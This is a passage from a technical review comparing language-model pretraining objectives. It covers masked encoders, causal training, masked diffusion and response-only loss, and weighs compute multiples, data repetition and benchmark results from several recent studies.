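| 100% | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
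| 50% | 0.71 billion | 28 billion | 14 billion | 40 |
| 20% | 0.45 billion | 45 billion | 9 billion | 100 |
| 15% | 0.39 billion | 52 billion | 7.7 billion | 133 |

The assumption that scored and unscored tokens take the same compute is reasonable for BERT, where both pass through every layer, but not for RedLLM, where unscored tokens pass through only about half of the parameters. The assumption that all scored tokens are equally useful is much less reasonable.

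### OptiBERT: how much more text an encoder needs

Dervishi, Allauzen and colleagues (2025), in *Training compute-optimal transformer encoder models*, measured how best to divide compute between model size and data for masked encoders. They first used 512 runs to find good learning rates and batch sizes. They then trained 16 to 21 combinations of model size and data at each of eight compute budgets, from about 5 × 10^16 to 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, masking 20 percent of the tokens in all of these runs.

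The paper concludes that the best ratio of data to model size is 10 to 100 times as high for encoders as for autoregressive models, which are trained to predict the next token. By the calculation above, masking 20 percent of tokens should raise the ratio only about fivefold, so sparse scoring seems at first to explain only part of the difference.

However, the size of the difference depends on how one interprets the runs. The team measures model size in training FLOPs per token, about 6 for each parameter, so Hoffmann and colleagues' 20 tokens per parameter becomes about 3.3 in these units. The parabolas fitted to the isoFLOP curves put the best ratio for encoders between 10 and 20 in the same units, only three to six times as high. The eight models the team selected as compute-optimal had 51 to 172 tokens per parameter, with a geometric mean of about 100. These parameter counts leave out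 the vocabulary tables, and including them would noticeably lower the ratio for the smallest models.

The higher multiples come from fitting the Chinchilla formula to the same runs. The fit gives α = 0.326 ± 0.04 and β = 0.236 ± 0.05. With the fitted A and B, the best ratio is about 10 times the usual one at 10^19 FLOPs and about 30 times at 10^22. The paper also gives a coefficient for the best model size, but it is about ten times what the fitted A and B imply. The multiple grows as C^0.16 because α is larger than β. The uncertainty on that exponent is 0.18, so the data are compatible with no growth. The parabolas give a smaller exponent, 0.08 ± 0.04.

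The later paper by Dervishi, Videau and LeCun puts the optimum at about 15 in the same units, or roughly 90 tokens per parameter, which is 4.5 times Chinchilla's ratio. The sparse-scoring formula gives a factor of 3.9 with the encoder fit's own exponents and 5.2 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. Sparse scoring could therefore account for most of the shift within the range of budgets the team tested.

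Dervishi and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained 128 models at three budgets from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPs, with masking rates from 5 to 95 percent and a wide range of data-to-model ratios. If only the number of scored tokens mattered, models with heavier masking should have done best with less text per parameter. They found no such relationship in the MTEB scores.

This result counts against the simple formula, but it isn't decisive. The paper groups the models into three grids of 36 cells, which leaves little more than one model per cell. It also measures fine-tuned MTEB performance, while the optimal ratios came from training loss. Most importantly, a higher masking rate both adds predictions and removes context. The benefit of more predictions may cancel the harm of less context, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of scoring more tokens.

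Encoders need more text only up to a point. NeoBERT, a 2025 encoder with 198 million non-vocabulary parameters, was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, over 10,000 per parameter. OptiBERT, with 239 million parameters and 41 billion tokens, averaged 51.5 on MTEB against NeoBERT's 51.3 and used about a fortieth of the compute. NeoBERT was still well ahead on MTEB's retrieval tasks, 31.6 to 23.3.

### Why scored tokens differ in value

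Masking determines both how much of the text is hidden from the model and how many tokens the model has to predict, although researchers can vary the two separately. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) did so in encoders with 354 million parameters. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

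| Text hidden | Tokens predicted | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 | 92.2 |

When 20 percent of the text is hidden, doubling the number of predictions raises the MNLI score by 1.6 points. When the model predicts 40 percent of the tokens, hiding less text raises the score by up to 2.4 points. The same number of predictions therefore produces a higher score when the model can see more context. This improvement requires more computation, because predicting 40 percent of the tokens while hiding only 5 percent at a time takes eight differently masked copies of each passage.

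Causal and masked training also differ in how much context the model has for each prediction. In causal training, the model uses only the preceding tokens, which average half of the passage, and it has almost no context for the first few predictions. In masked training at a 15 percent masking rate, it can use the unmasked 85 percent of the passage, on both sides of the missing token. This training is more useful for tasks where the model receives the whole text than for writing a continuation.

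How much a model learns from a prediction also depends on how hard the prediction is. Wettig and colleagues give the example of a mask followed by "Kong", which a model can fill in with "Hong" without reading anything else. Once the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 nats and the prediction hardly changes the parameters. Causal training has the same problem, since "Kong" is easy to predict after "Hong". A model can also learn little from a very hard prediction if the visible text doesn't determine the answer.

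Masking more tokens makes them much harder to predict. Perplexity was 17.7 at 15 percent masking, 69.4 at 40 percent and 1,141 at 80 percent, corresponding to losses of about 2.9, 4.2 and 7.0 nats. Yet the model trained with 80 percent masking scored 80.8 on MNLI, compared with 84.2 at 15 percent and 84.5 at 40 percent. The best masking rate rose with model size, from 15 percent for a model with 51 million parameters to 40 percent for the largest. Larger models may make better use of the limited context that remains after masking.

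Finally, predictions from the same passage overlap in what they teach. A passage about Hong Kong produces many predictions that push the parameters in similar directions. Suppose that a passage yields n error signals of equal variance and that any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent signals. With an invented correlation of 0.01, scoring all 1,000 tokens of a passage is worth about 91 independent signals, and scoring 150 is worth about 60. The model makes 6.7 times as many predictions but gets only 1.5 times as much independent information. Wettig and colleagues similarly compare extra predictions to a larger batch, which reduces noise in each update but has diminishing returns.

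The 2026 encoder study offers one measurement of how strong the overlap is in practice. Its model, CrossBERT, adds a small module to the encoder that predicts the hidden tokens through cross-attention. The encoder reads half of a passage while the module predicts the other half, and then the halves swap roles, so every token is scored once. Dervishi and colleagues report that this matches ordinary masking with half as much text. In their comparison, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output scored 73.8 with the swap and 73.1 without it.

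A second set of predictions from the same passage was thus about as useful as predictions from new text, which suggests that the overlap did little harm in this case. Using each passage twice reduces the amount of text needed but not the compute, because processing both halves doubles the work per passage and the number of scored tokens per FLOP stays the same.

### Causal training starts faster, masked training ends higher

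Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared the two objectives in models with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. Each base model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with either causal language modelling or masked language modelling at masking rates of 20 to 50 percent. The researchers trained 38 models in all, including those on the mixed schedules described below, and completed over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Every model used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, regardless of its pretraining objective.

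At 610 million parameters and 40 percent masking, the causal model led the masked model on text classification and question answering for about the first 24 billion training tokens, and on retrieval for about the first 47 billion. On token classification, which includes finding the names of people and places, it stayed ahead until the end of training. Both models pass every token through every parameter, so comparing them at equal token counts is close to comparing them at equal compute.

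By the end of training, the masked model was better than the causal model on most tasks. Its advantage was largest in question answering. With larger models, the gap widened on text classification and narrowed on retrieval. No single masking rate was best for every model size and task.

Causal training's early lead is expected, because masked training scores fewer tokens. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, scoring only 40 percent of tokens raises the predicted loss by 0.23 nats after 5 billion tokens but by only 0.08 after 100 billion. The formula explains why the masked model's disadvantage shrinks but not why it overtakes the causal model, since under the formula's assumptions scoring fewer tokens never helps. The masked model must have another advantage, probably that it is trained to use context on both sides of a word.

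Some of that benefit may come from familiarity with the test conditions. The causal model had at most 1,000 fine-tuning steps, of 32 examples each, to learn to use later tokens. The study doesn't separate the effect of the masked objective from that of the bidirectional attention that comes with it.

The researchers next split each run into causal training followed by masked training. They tried total budgets of 12,000, 22,000 and 42,000 steps, with 42,000 steps covering the full 100 billion tokens. Spending the first quarter of the run on causal training reliably beat masked training alone, and even spending three-quarters gave comparable results. Starting with causal training also made the final model less sensitive to the masking rate.

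Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained finished causal and masked models for another 22,000 steps with the masked objective, about 52 billion tokens. The model that started as causal was then clearly better on text classification, still ahead on token classification, and about level on question answering and retrieval. They conclude that adapting an existing causal model is currently the best way to get a strong encoder. BigScience's causal decoder had similarly gained from a late phase of span-corruption training.

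### Ettin: the same comparison with up to 2 trillion tokens

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with much more training. Their Ettin models come in encoder and decoder pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in a pair share their data, layer dimensions and training recipe, and differ only in objective and attention mask. The encoders mask 30 percent of tokens for most of training and 15 percent in the last phase.

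Each kind of model was better at its usual tasks. On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Decoders did better on average on the generative benchmarks, which include tests of general knowledge and of choosing how a text continues, but there were exceptions. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 35.6 and the decoder of the same size scored 33.6.

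Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on 50 billion tokens with the opposite objective. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder improved at retrieval but still scored below the original encoder, 41.4 to 42.2, and its classification scores barely changed. Encoders converted into decoders fell further behind the original decoders on generative tasks as model size increased. At 1 billion parameters, the converted encoder scored 18.9 on GSM8K and the original decoder 32.0, although the converted encoder scored higher on MMLU, 37.0 to 27.0.

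Weller and colleagues attribute the earlier success of causal-then-masked training to its use of little data, since computing a loss on every token helps most when data is limited. The Chinchilla formula supports the direction of this argument, because scoring 30 percent of tokens raises the predicted loss by 0.11 nats at 100 billion tokens and by 0.04 at 2 trillion. Starting with a causal objective should therefore help less in a longer run.

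The experiments also differ in the share of training that was masked. Both conversions used about 50 billion tokens, which was a third of the total in the 100-billion-token study but about 2 percent in Ettin's full-length runs. Long causal training may affect a model in ways that such a short masked phase can't change. Ettin includes no model that switched objectives a quarter of the way through, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from an early causal phase at 2 trillion tokens.

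## Masked diffusion against next-token prediction, on fresh and repeated text

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with a row of masks and replacing a few at a time, in almost any order, until none remain. Its training resembles that of a masked encoder, except that the share of masked text varies from almost none to all of it, so the model also learns to generate text with little or no context. Research on these models includes a very large isoFLOP comparison of encoder-decoder and decoder-only designs, and much of the evidence on the effects of training on the same text many times.

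### What the model learns to predict

For each training passage, the training program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network reads the damaged passage bidirectionally and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, use the following loss, averaged over t and over the random masks, where the sum runs over the hidden tokens:

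(1/t) × Σ −log p(x_i | visible tokens)

A share t of the tokens is hidden on average, so dividing by t gives a passage the same weight at every masking rate.

This loss is an upper bound on the model's true loss on the text, and a two-token text shows why. Take "Hong Kong", with H for the first token and K for the second. Both are hidden with probability t², and only H is hidden with probability t(1 − t), as is only K. Dividing by t and averaging over all values of t gives each case a weight of one half, so the loss is

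½[−log p(H) − log p(K | H)] + ½[−log p(K) − log p(H | K)]

This is the average of the losses from writing "Hong" first and from writing "Kong" first. For a longer passage, the average runs over every possible order. A perfect model would have the same total loss in any order, but a real one has a higher loss in some orders than in others and has to divide its capacity among all of them.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, suggest two reasons why causal models learn more from each FLOP than masked diffusion models. One is that causal models can specialize in a single prediction order. The other is that masked diffusion models score only the hidden tokens, which are half of the text on average. Under the sparse-scoring formula used for masked encoders, scoring half of the tokens would give a compute multiple of only 2. The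 measured multiple is far higher, so most of it must have another cause, plausibly the need to learn every order.

### From a multiple of 16 to a multiple of 3

Nie and colleagues ran isoFLOP studies of masked diffusion and causal models at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The models differed only in the attention mask and one extra vocabulary entry for the mask token. The training data, SlimPajama, has 627 billion tokens, so no run had to repeat any. Masked diffusion improved with compute at about the same rate as causal modelling but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Its best model size was about half that of a causal model. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduces the factor of 16 and lowers it to 14 by using a less noisy version of the training loss.

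Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that the figure of 16 reflects outdated methods. They trained ten kinds of model in 1,741 runs, which took about 136,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. They kept the data and most of the training settings of Nie and colleagues but counted FLOPs exactly, including attention and the output layer. They got a multiple of 17.8 at 10^20 FLOPs when they used the old scoring method.

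The first change was to the scoring. The upper bound averages over random orders, but in use a diffusion model usually fills in the token it is most confident about at each step. That rule depends only on the tokens already filled in, so it determines a single order for any text. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the correct tokens in that order gives an exact likelihood, which can be compared directly with a causal model's. Scoring the same trained models this way lowered the multiple to 12.8, although a few of the weaker models had a slightly higher loss in the confidence order than under the bound.

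The second change was block diffusion, which cuts a passage into blocks and writes them from left to right, using diffusion only within each block. Training on all blocks at once requires a clean copy of the passage as context and a damaged copy for the model to repair. A decoder-only model sends both copies through every layer, which nearly doubles the compute for each training step. An encoder-decoder sends the clean copy through the encoder and the damaged copy through the decoder.

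The following table applies the published cost formulas to a model with about 472 million parameters, 18 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The block models use blocks of 32 tokens. The encoder-decoder has 14 of its layers in the decoder, and its cross-attention adds about 92 million parameters.

| Model | Training FLOPs per token | Tokens for 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3.4 billion | 30 billion |
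| Masked diffusion, whole passage | 3.6 billion | 27 billion |
| Block diffusion, decoder-only | 6.5 billion | 15 billion |
| Block diffusion, encoder-decoder | 3.9 billion | 26 billion |

The next table gives the compute multiples relative to a causal model at 10^20 FLOPs, all with exact likelihoods.

| Tokens written together | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 12.8 | – |
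| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Even with the decoder-only design, blocks of 32 tokens lower the multiple from 12.8 to 9.6. Working from left to right helps more than the extra compute per training step hurts. The multiple keeps falling as the blocks shrink, and a block of one token would restore the ordinary left-to-right order. Much of diffusion's disadvantage therefore seems to come from giving up that order.

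The model with the multiple of 3.0 uses blocks of 4, so it can write at most four tokens in each pass. This limits the main attraction of diffusion, which is writing many tokens at once. Wang and colleagues mainly used blocks of 8 to 32 because these sizes make good use of a chip that serves a moderate number of users. They included blocks of 4 for reference, although some released diffusion models are trained with that size.

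### Why the encoder-decoder wins at block diffusion

The encoder-decoder's multiple is 19 to 27 percent lower than the decoder-only model's at every block size. The upper bound gives the same ranking as the exact likelihood. The better architecture depends on the training objective, since in next-token prediction the decoder-only DecLLM led RedLLM over most of the compute-optimal frontier, and the Brown study's decoder-only model beat its double decoder.

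Wang and colleagues suggest that each stack benefits from doing only one job, but the encoder-decoder's lower compute per token could explain the result by itself. For the same compute, the encoder-decoder in the cost table trains on about 1.7 times as much text as the decoder-only block model. Next-token prediction offers no such saving, because a causal model's single pass over a token both represents it as context for later tokens and predicts the next one. Splitting the layers between two stacks then gives each prediction fewer layers without removing any duplicated work. Comparing the models at equal numbers of tokens would show whether specialization adds anything.

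The encoder-decoder's advantage also shrinks within the tested range. With blocks of 32, the fitted curves are about 0.07 nats apart at 6 × 10^18 FLOPs and 0.03 nats apart at 10^20. If both power laws continued, the decoder-only design would overtake at roughly 10^22 FLOPs. This estimate extrapolates far from two slopes that differ by only 0.003, so it is weak evidence of a crossing. Still, the shrinking gap means the advantage may not hold for models the size of RedLLM.

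### How deep the decoder should be

To avoid handicapping the encoder-decoder with a bad split, Wang and colleagues trained it with many different decoder depths at each size and budget. This accounts for most of their 1,741 runs. The best share of layers for the decoder followed a simple rule, where b is the block size:

L_dec / L ≈ 0.556 + 0.043 × log2(b)

The rule puts 64 percent of the layers in the decoder for blocks of 4 and 77 percent for blocks of 32. A 24-layer model with blocks of 16 should therefore have 17 or 18 decoder layers. Model size had no detectable effect on the best share, and the training budget had a small one. The exact choice matters little, since the rule came within 0.005 nats of the best tested split in 90 of 104 cases with blocks of 8 to 32.

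Both copies of a passage have the same length here, so moving a layer from one stack to the other hardly changes the training compute. The preference for a deep decoder therefore shows that layers are more useful there than in the encoder. This supports the suspicion that RedLLM and the double decoder use too few layers to process nearby text. RedLLM gives half of its layers to the decoder, and most of the double decoders give it a third. However, a diffusion decoder has to repair damaged text in several steps, which may need more depth than predicting the next token, so the preference for a deep decoder may not carry over to either model.

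### The gap at a larger budget

Wang and colleagues then tested their predictions at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, three times the largest budget used to fit the curves. They trained the causal model and the encoder-decoder with blocks of 16 and 32, using three model sizes for each. The measured loss gaps to the causal model were close to the predictions, at 0.262 nats for blocks of 16 (predicted 0.257) and 0.297 nats for blocks of 32 (predicted 0.294).

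The compute multiple was less stable because the loss curves flatten at this budget, so the same gap in loss corresponds to more compute. As in the main results, the multiples come from finding the compute budget at which a causal model reaches each encoder-decoder's measured loss. They are about 7.1 for blocks of 16 and 8.9 for blocks of 32, compared with 6.3 and 7.8 at 10^20 FLOPs.

A fit with a floor on the loss leads to the same conclusion. With the best-fitting floor of 1.5 nats, the scaling exponent is 0.147 for the causal model and 0.131 for the encoder-decoder with blocks of 16. The multiple would then grow by about 13 percent each time the budget triples, which matches the observed growth. This suggests that causal models improve relative to encoder-decoders as budgets grow. The evidence is thin, though, because each held-out result is the best of only three model sizes, or of up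 to nine models for an encoder-decoder.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They used only one random seed. They also used the same learning rate and batch size for every model, which Porian and colleagues had shown can distort a scaling curve. They computed the exact likelihood for only one order of filling in tokens. Their largest compute budget is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train the 8B RedLLM.

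Diffusion's compute disadvantage is much smaller when measured by benchmark scores than by loss. At 10^20 FLOPs, the causal model averaged 44.5 percent on eight multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, the encoder-decoder with blocks of 32 averaged 41.5, and the whole-passage model averaged 40.9. The causal model had not passed either diffusion score at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs but had passed both by 6 × 10^19. This implies that diffusion needs roughly 2 to 3 times as much compute to match the causal model's scores, instead of the 7.8 and 12.8 times implied by the losses. Nie and colleagues similarly found that a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, a causal model of the same size and training compute, on four of eight tests.

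The benchmark differences between the two architectures are too small to confirm the ranking by loss. The encoder-decoder scores 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the decoder-only block model at three block sizes and 0.3 points lower at the fourth.

### Converting a causal model instead

A laboratory can avoid most of the extra pretraining compute by starting from a trained causal model, as Google did when it converted Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion used less than 10 percent as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active for each token.

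DiffusionGemma also differs from the models in the isoFLOP study. It replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, which lets it revise a token it has already filled in. Wang and colleagues cite a compute multiple of 23 for pretraining with this kind of noise. DiffusionGemma's encoder and decoder share weights, so it doesn't test the benefit of separate stacks.

The converted model can still write one token at a time, which helps show where it loses quality. The scores below are for models that reason at length before answering.

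| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |

In mathematics and science, most of the drop comes from writing by diffusion. In programming and general knowledge, most of the drop remains when the model writes one token at a time, so it probably comes from the extra training. In exchange, DiffusionGemma writes about 1,480 tokens per second for a single user on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 using a standard speedup method. From around 32 simultaneous requests upward, Gemma 4 produces more text in total than DiffusionGemma.

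### When masked diffusion overtakes on repeated text

In all the isoFLOP studies above, more compute also meant more fresh text. A model that needs 16 times the compute under those conditions might need the extra operations, or it might need the extra text. Efficiency per FLOP measures how low the loss gets for a given amount of computation, while efficiency per unique token measures how low it gets from a fixed collection of text, however many times the model trains on it.

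Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 causal and 100 masked diffusion models on fixed collections of 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs (passes through the data). With 100 million tokens, the best causal model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made causal models worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. Its true loss may be lower because 3.55 is an upper bound, so the diffusion model's lead may be larger than these figures show.

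To measure how much repetition is worth, the researchers used a formula from earlier work on causal models. If a model reads U unique tokens for E epochs, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

R sets how quickly the value of repetition fades. After R repetitions, another repetition is worth about 37 percent as much as fresh text. The fits gave R ≈ 31 for causal models and R ≈ 494 for masked diffusion. The table gives the resulting D′ as a multiple of the unique text.

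| Epochs | Causal | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 26 | 48 |
| 100 | 31 | 91 |
| 500 | 32 | 315 |

For either kind of model, training for four epochs is almost as good as training once on four times as much fresh text. At 100 epochs, the diffusion model still gets most of the benefit it would get from fresh text, while the causal model has almost stopped gaining. The formula underestimates the causal model's loss at high epoch counts because the predicted loss can only level off, whereas the measured loss eventually rises. This may be why the formula explained only 76 percent of the variation among causal models, compared with 98 percent among diffusion models.

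Masked diffusion pays for this with compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the budget at which it overtakes causal modelling grows as

C_crit ∝ U^2.174

Doubling the unique text therefore raises the required compute about 4.5 times. The fitted curve gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs for 100 million tokens and about 2 × 10^28 for a trillion. The second figure is extrapolated from datasets ten thousand times smaller and could be wrong by a large factor. Even so, it suggests that causal models are well ahead when text is plentiful, since the 8B DecLLM used less than 10^23 FLOPs on a dataset of about a trillion tokens.

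Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same kind of crossing at larger scales. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models overtook causal models before training ended when there were 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, but generally not when there were more. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as a causal model trained on 1.5 billion, and was still improving. Better text delayed the crossing slightly, and larger models brought it forward because the larger causal models overfitted sooner.

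The team's largest test trained two models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code. Each model trained for about 150 epochs, or roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. The diffusion model took the lead early in training on MBPP, a programming test with worked examples, but caught up only near the end on HumanEval, which gives no examples.

Both crossings came far earlier than the approximately 10^24 FLOPs that the formula of Prabhudesai and colleagues gives for 10 billion unique tokens. This is partly because the formula is for the loss of the best model of each kind at a given budget, whereas Ni and colleagues compared task scores for two models of equal size. A causal model can overfit less by being smaller or stopping earlier, but a comparison at equal size and equal epochs rules out both. The crossings at equal size therefore probably make diffusion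 look better than it would to a laboratory free to choose the model size.

On repeated text, one causal model's multiple-choice scores also kept improving after its validation loss began to rise. Overfitting made the model assign lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers, but the gap between them continued to grow. A study that stops training a causal model when its validation loss rises may therefore underestimate how much the model can still learn.

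Masked diffusion eventually overfits too. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting within their budget, but Ni and colleagues found it in runs of up to 1,000 epochs, and it began sooner with larger models and with less text. They also estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as many training FLOPs as causal modelling to reach its full potential on a fixed dataset.

### Is diffusion itself responsible?

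Because the masks change every epoch, a masked diffusion model gets a new prediction task each time a passage is repeated, while a causal model always processes the same words in the same order. If this difference explains the results, varying a causal model's training should help it as well.

Two studies partly disagree on whether masking or dropout helps causal models trained on repeated text. When Ni and colleagues randomly masked 10 percent of a causal model's input, the model improved but still fell well short of diffusion. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had a similar effect. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no improvement from masking tokens or from dropping attention weights. However, they trained those causal models for 50 epochs and compared them with a diffusion model trained for 500.

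*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) gives the strongest evidence for a simpler explanation, that most of diffusion's advantage comes from hiding parts of the input and the diffusion loss adds little. It compares a full diffusion model, an ordinary causal model, and a model with diffusion's masked input but the causal loss. The ordinary model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, while the other two kept improving and had nearly identical losses and task scores. Diffusion-style masking also worked better than masking at a single fixed rate, perhaps because it mixes light and heavy masking.

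Changing the order of the text can have a similar effect. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained causal models with 278 million parameters on the same text in several shuffled orders. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 orders it approached diffusion's loss after 100 epochs. So a decoder-only model that predicts one token at a time can gain much of diffusion's resistance to overfitting if its training is varied enough.

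### Training on both objectives at once

Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained one ordinary decoder-only network on both objectives, changing only the input and attention mask between them. The network processes intact text from left to right for causal modelling and masked text bidirectionally for masked diffusion. In both cases, the vector at one position predicts the token at the next, so the two objectives can share every parameter.

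The researchers trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens in total. They varied how often the text repeated, from once to 128 times, and the share of training spent on causal modelling. The table compares the best mixture with purely causal training when both models write from left to right. The scores are averages over nine tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

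| Times the model reads the text | Unique tokens | Causal share in the best mixture | Mixed training | Causal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 1 billion | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 128 | 250 million | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

The models in each row have the same size and read the same number of tokens, so their training compute is nearly equal. With heavy repetition, the mixture is therefore better per FLOP as well as per unique token. With fresh text, the 0.8-point difference is small enough to be noise, and Samuel and Charpentier treat such differences as negligible. They recommend a causal share of about 63/64 when the text repeats 16 times or fewer. For more than 32 repetitions, they suggest limiting causal training to roughly 16 passes through the text and using masked diffusion for the rest.

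Even with fresh text, mixed models needed only a small amount of masked training to outperform pure diffusion models when both used context on both sides. This fits the earlier result that encoders do well when they start with causal training. Models seem able to learn most of what they need for bidirectional prediction from next-token prediction, which gives more feedback per FLOP.

Mixed training also enabled the models to process a prompt bidirectionally. Switching to a bidirectional prefix at test time, with no further training, raised the scores of most mixed models by over one point. BigScience's causal models had gained almost nothing from a similar switch during fine-tuning. A small amount of bidirectional training during pretraining may therefore provide some of the benefit of an encoder without adding a separate encoder stack. The experiment covers only one model size and one token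 budget, so the best mixture for a large model could differ.

### Encoder-decoders and repeated text

Less is known about how repetition affects ordinary encoder-decoders. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) reports fine-tuning results after span-corruption pretraining on web text that was either used once or repeated 256 times. Repetition lowered the score from 77.0 to 73.8 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 90.0 to 88.1 on SQuAD. In another test, repeating four times as much text the same number of times caused little degradation, which suggests that dataset size matters as well as the number of epochs.

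These losses are small for so much repetition, and span corruption may help because it can remove different words each time. But fine-tuning also gives a model new data and can hide damage from pretraining, so the scores aren't comparable with those of the purely causal models above. A fair test would train an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model on the same repeated text with the same objective, which none of these studies does.

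The 2023 paper includes the sparse control missing from the T5, BigScience and UL2 comparisons. Xue (2023), one of its authors, explains in a blog post that the team used a mixture-of-experts decoder to match the encoder-decoder in both compute and parameters. It trained both models and an ordinary decoder-only model on the same data with the same objective. The encoder-decoder was clearly better than the ordinary decoder-only model, but the mixture-of-experts decoder performed almost the same as the encoder-decoder. In that experiment, the encoder-decoder's advantage at equal compute came from its extra parameters, and a decoder-only model could get the same benefit without an encoder.

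## HRM-Text: training only on the answer

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where leaving tokens out of the loss helps, although on general text this usually looks like a handicap. The team, from the AI company Sapient Intelligence and MIT, trained a 1-billion-parameter language model from scratch on instructions paired with responses, with no earlier training on web text. The loss covers only the response, and the model reads the instruction bidirectionally. This is prefix language modelling, but the prefix ends where the instruction ends instead of at an arbitrary point in a web page. The model has no separate encoder, so the results are evidence about the training objective and the attention mask.

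HRM-Text also has an unusual recurrent design, with two stacks of 16 layers, L and H, that both process every token. The model runs L three times and H once, then repeats this sequence once. A token therefore passes through 128 layers, although only 32 have their own parameters. In training, the error signal eventually reaches the last five of the eight runs. Each run uses half of the model's N parameters, so the forward pass takes 8N FLOPs per token and the backward pass 10N. The total of 18N is three times what an ordinary Transformer uses, so an ordinary Transformer can train on about 170 billion tokens with the compute that HRM-Text uses for 60 billion.

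### The comparison at equal compute

To separate the effects, the team trained three ordinary Transformers, each with 1 billion parameters and about 10^21 FLOPs of compute. The first predicts every token, the second predicts only the response, and the third also reads the instruction bidirectionally. The second and third therefore train on fewer predictions than the first for the same compute. The team repeated the three setups with the recurrent design. The last column averages all eight benchmarks in the paper.

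| Model | Scored tokens | Attention to the instruction | MMLU | BoolQ | DROP | GSM8K | MATH | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All | Causal | 40.55 | 39.94 | 38.24 | 48.37 | 35.44 | 41.9 |
| Transformer | Response | Causal | 47.72 | 76.57 | 54.24 | 69.75 | 47.04 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | Response | Bidirectional | 53.15 | 83.58 | 75.30 | 75.06 | 48.36 | 65.3 |
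| Recurrent | All | Causal | 43.68 | 55.98 | 42.74 | 66.19 | 44.32 | 51.5 |
| Recurrent | Response | Causal | 50.60 | 67.28 | 62.39 | 79.91 | 54.18 | 62.3 |
| Recurrent | Response | Bidirectional | 60.73 | 86.18 | 82.21 | 84.53 | 56.16 | 73.4 |

Both changes help on every benchmark, but by different amounts. On GSM8K, training only on the response adds 21 points to the Transformer's score, and bidirectional reading adds 5. On DROP, they add 16 and 21 points respectively. A DROP prompt contains a passage that the model has to interpret, whereas a school mathematics problem is short and most of the reasoning is in the response.

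Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The first Transformer scored 39.94 on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, which is worse than random guessing. It probably gave many answers that the test did not accept, or favoured the wrong option. But format can't explain all of the gain, because Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on response tokens was substantially lower with response-only training, and lower again with a bidirectional prefix.

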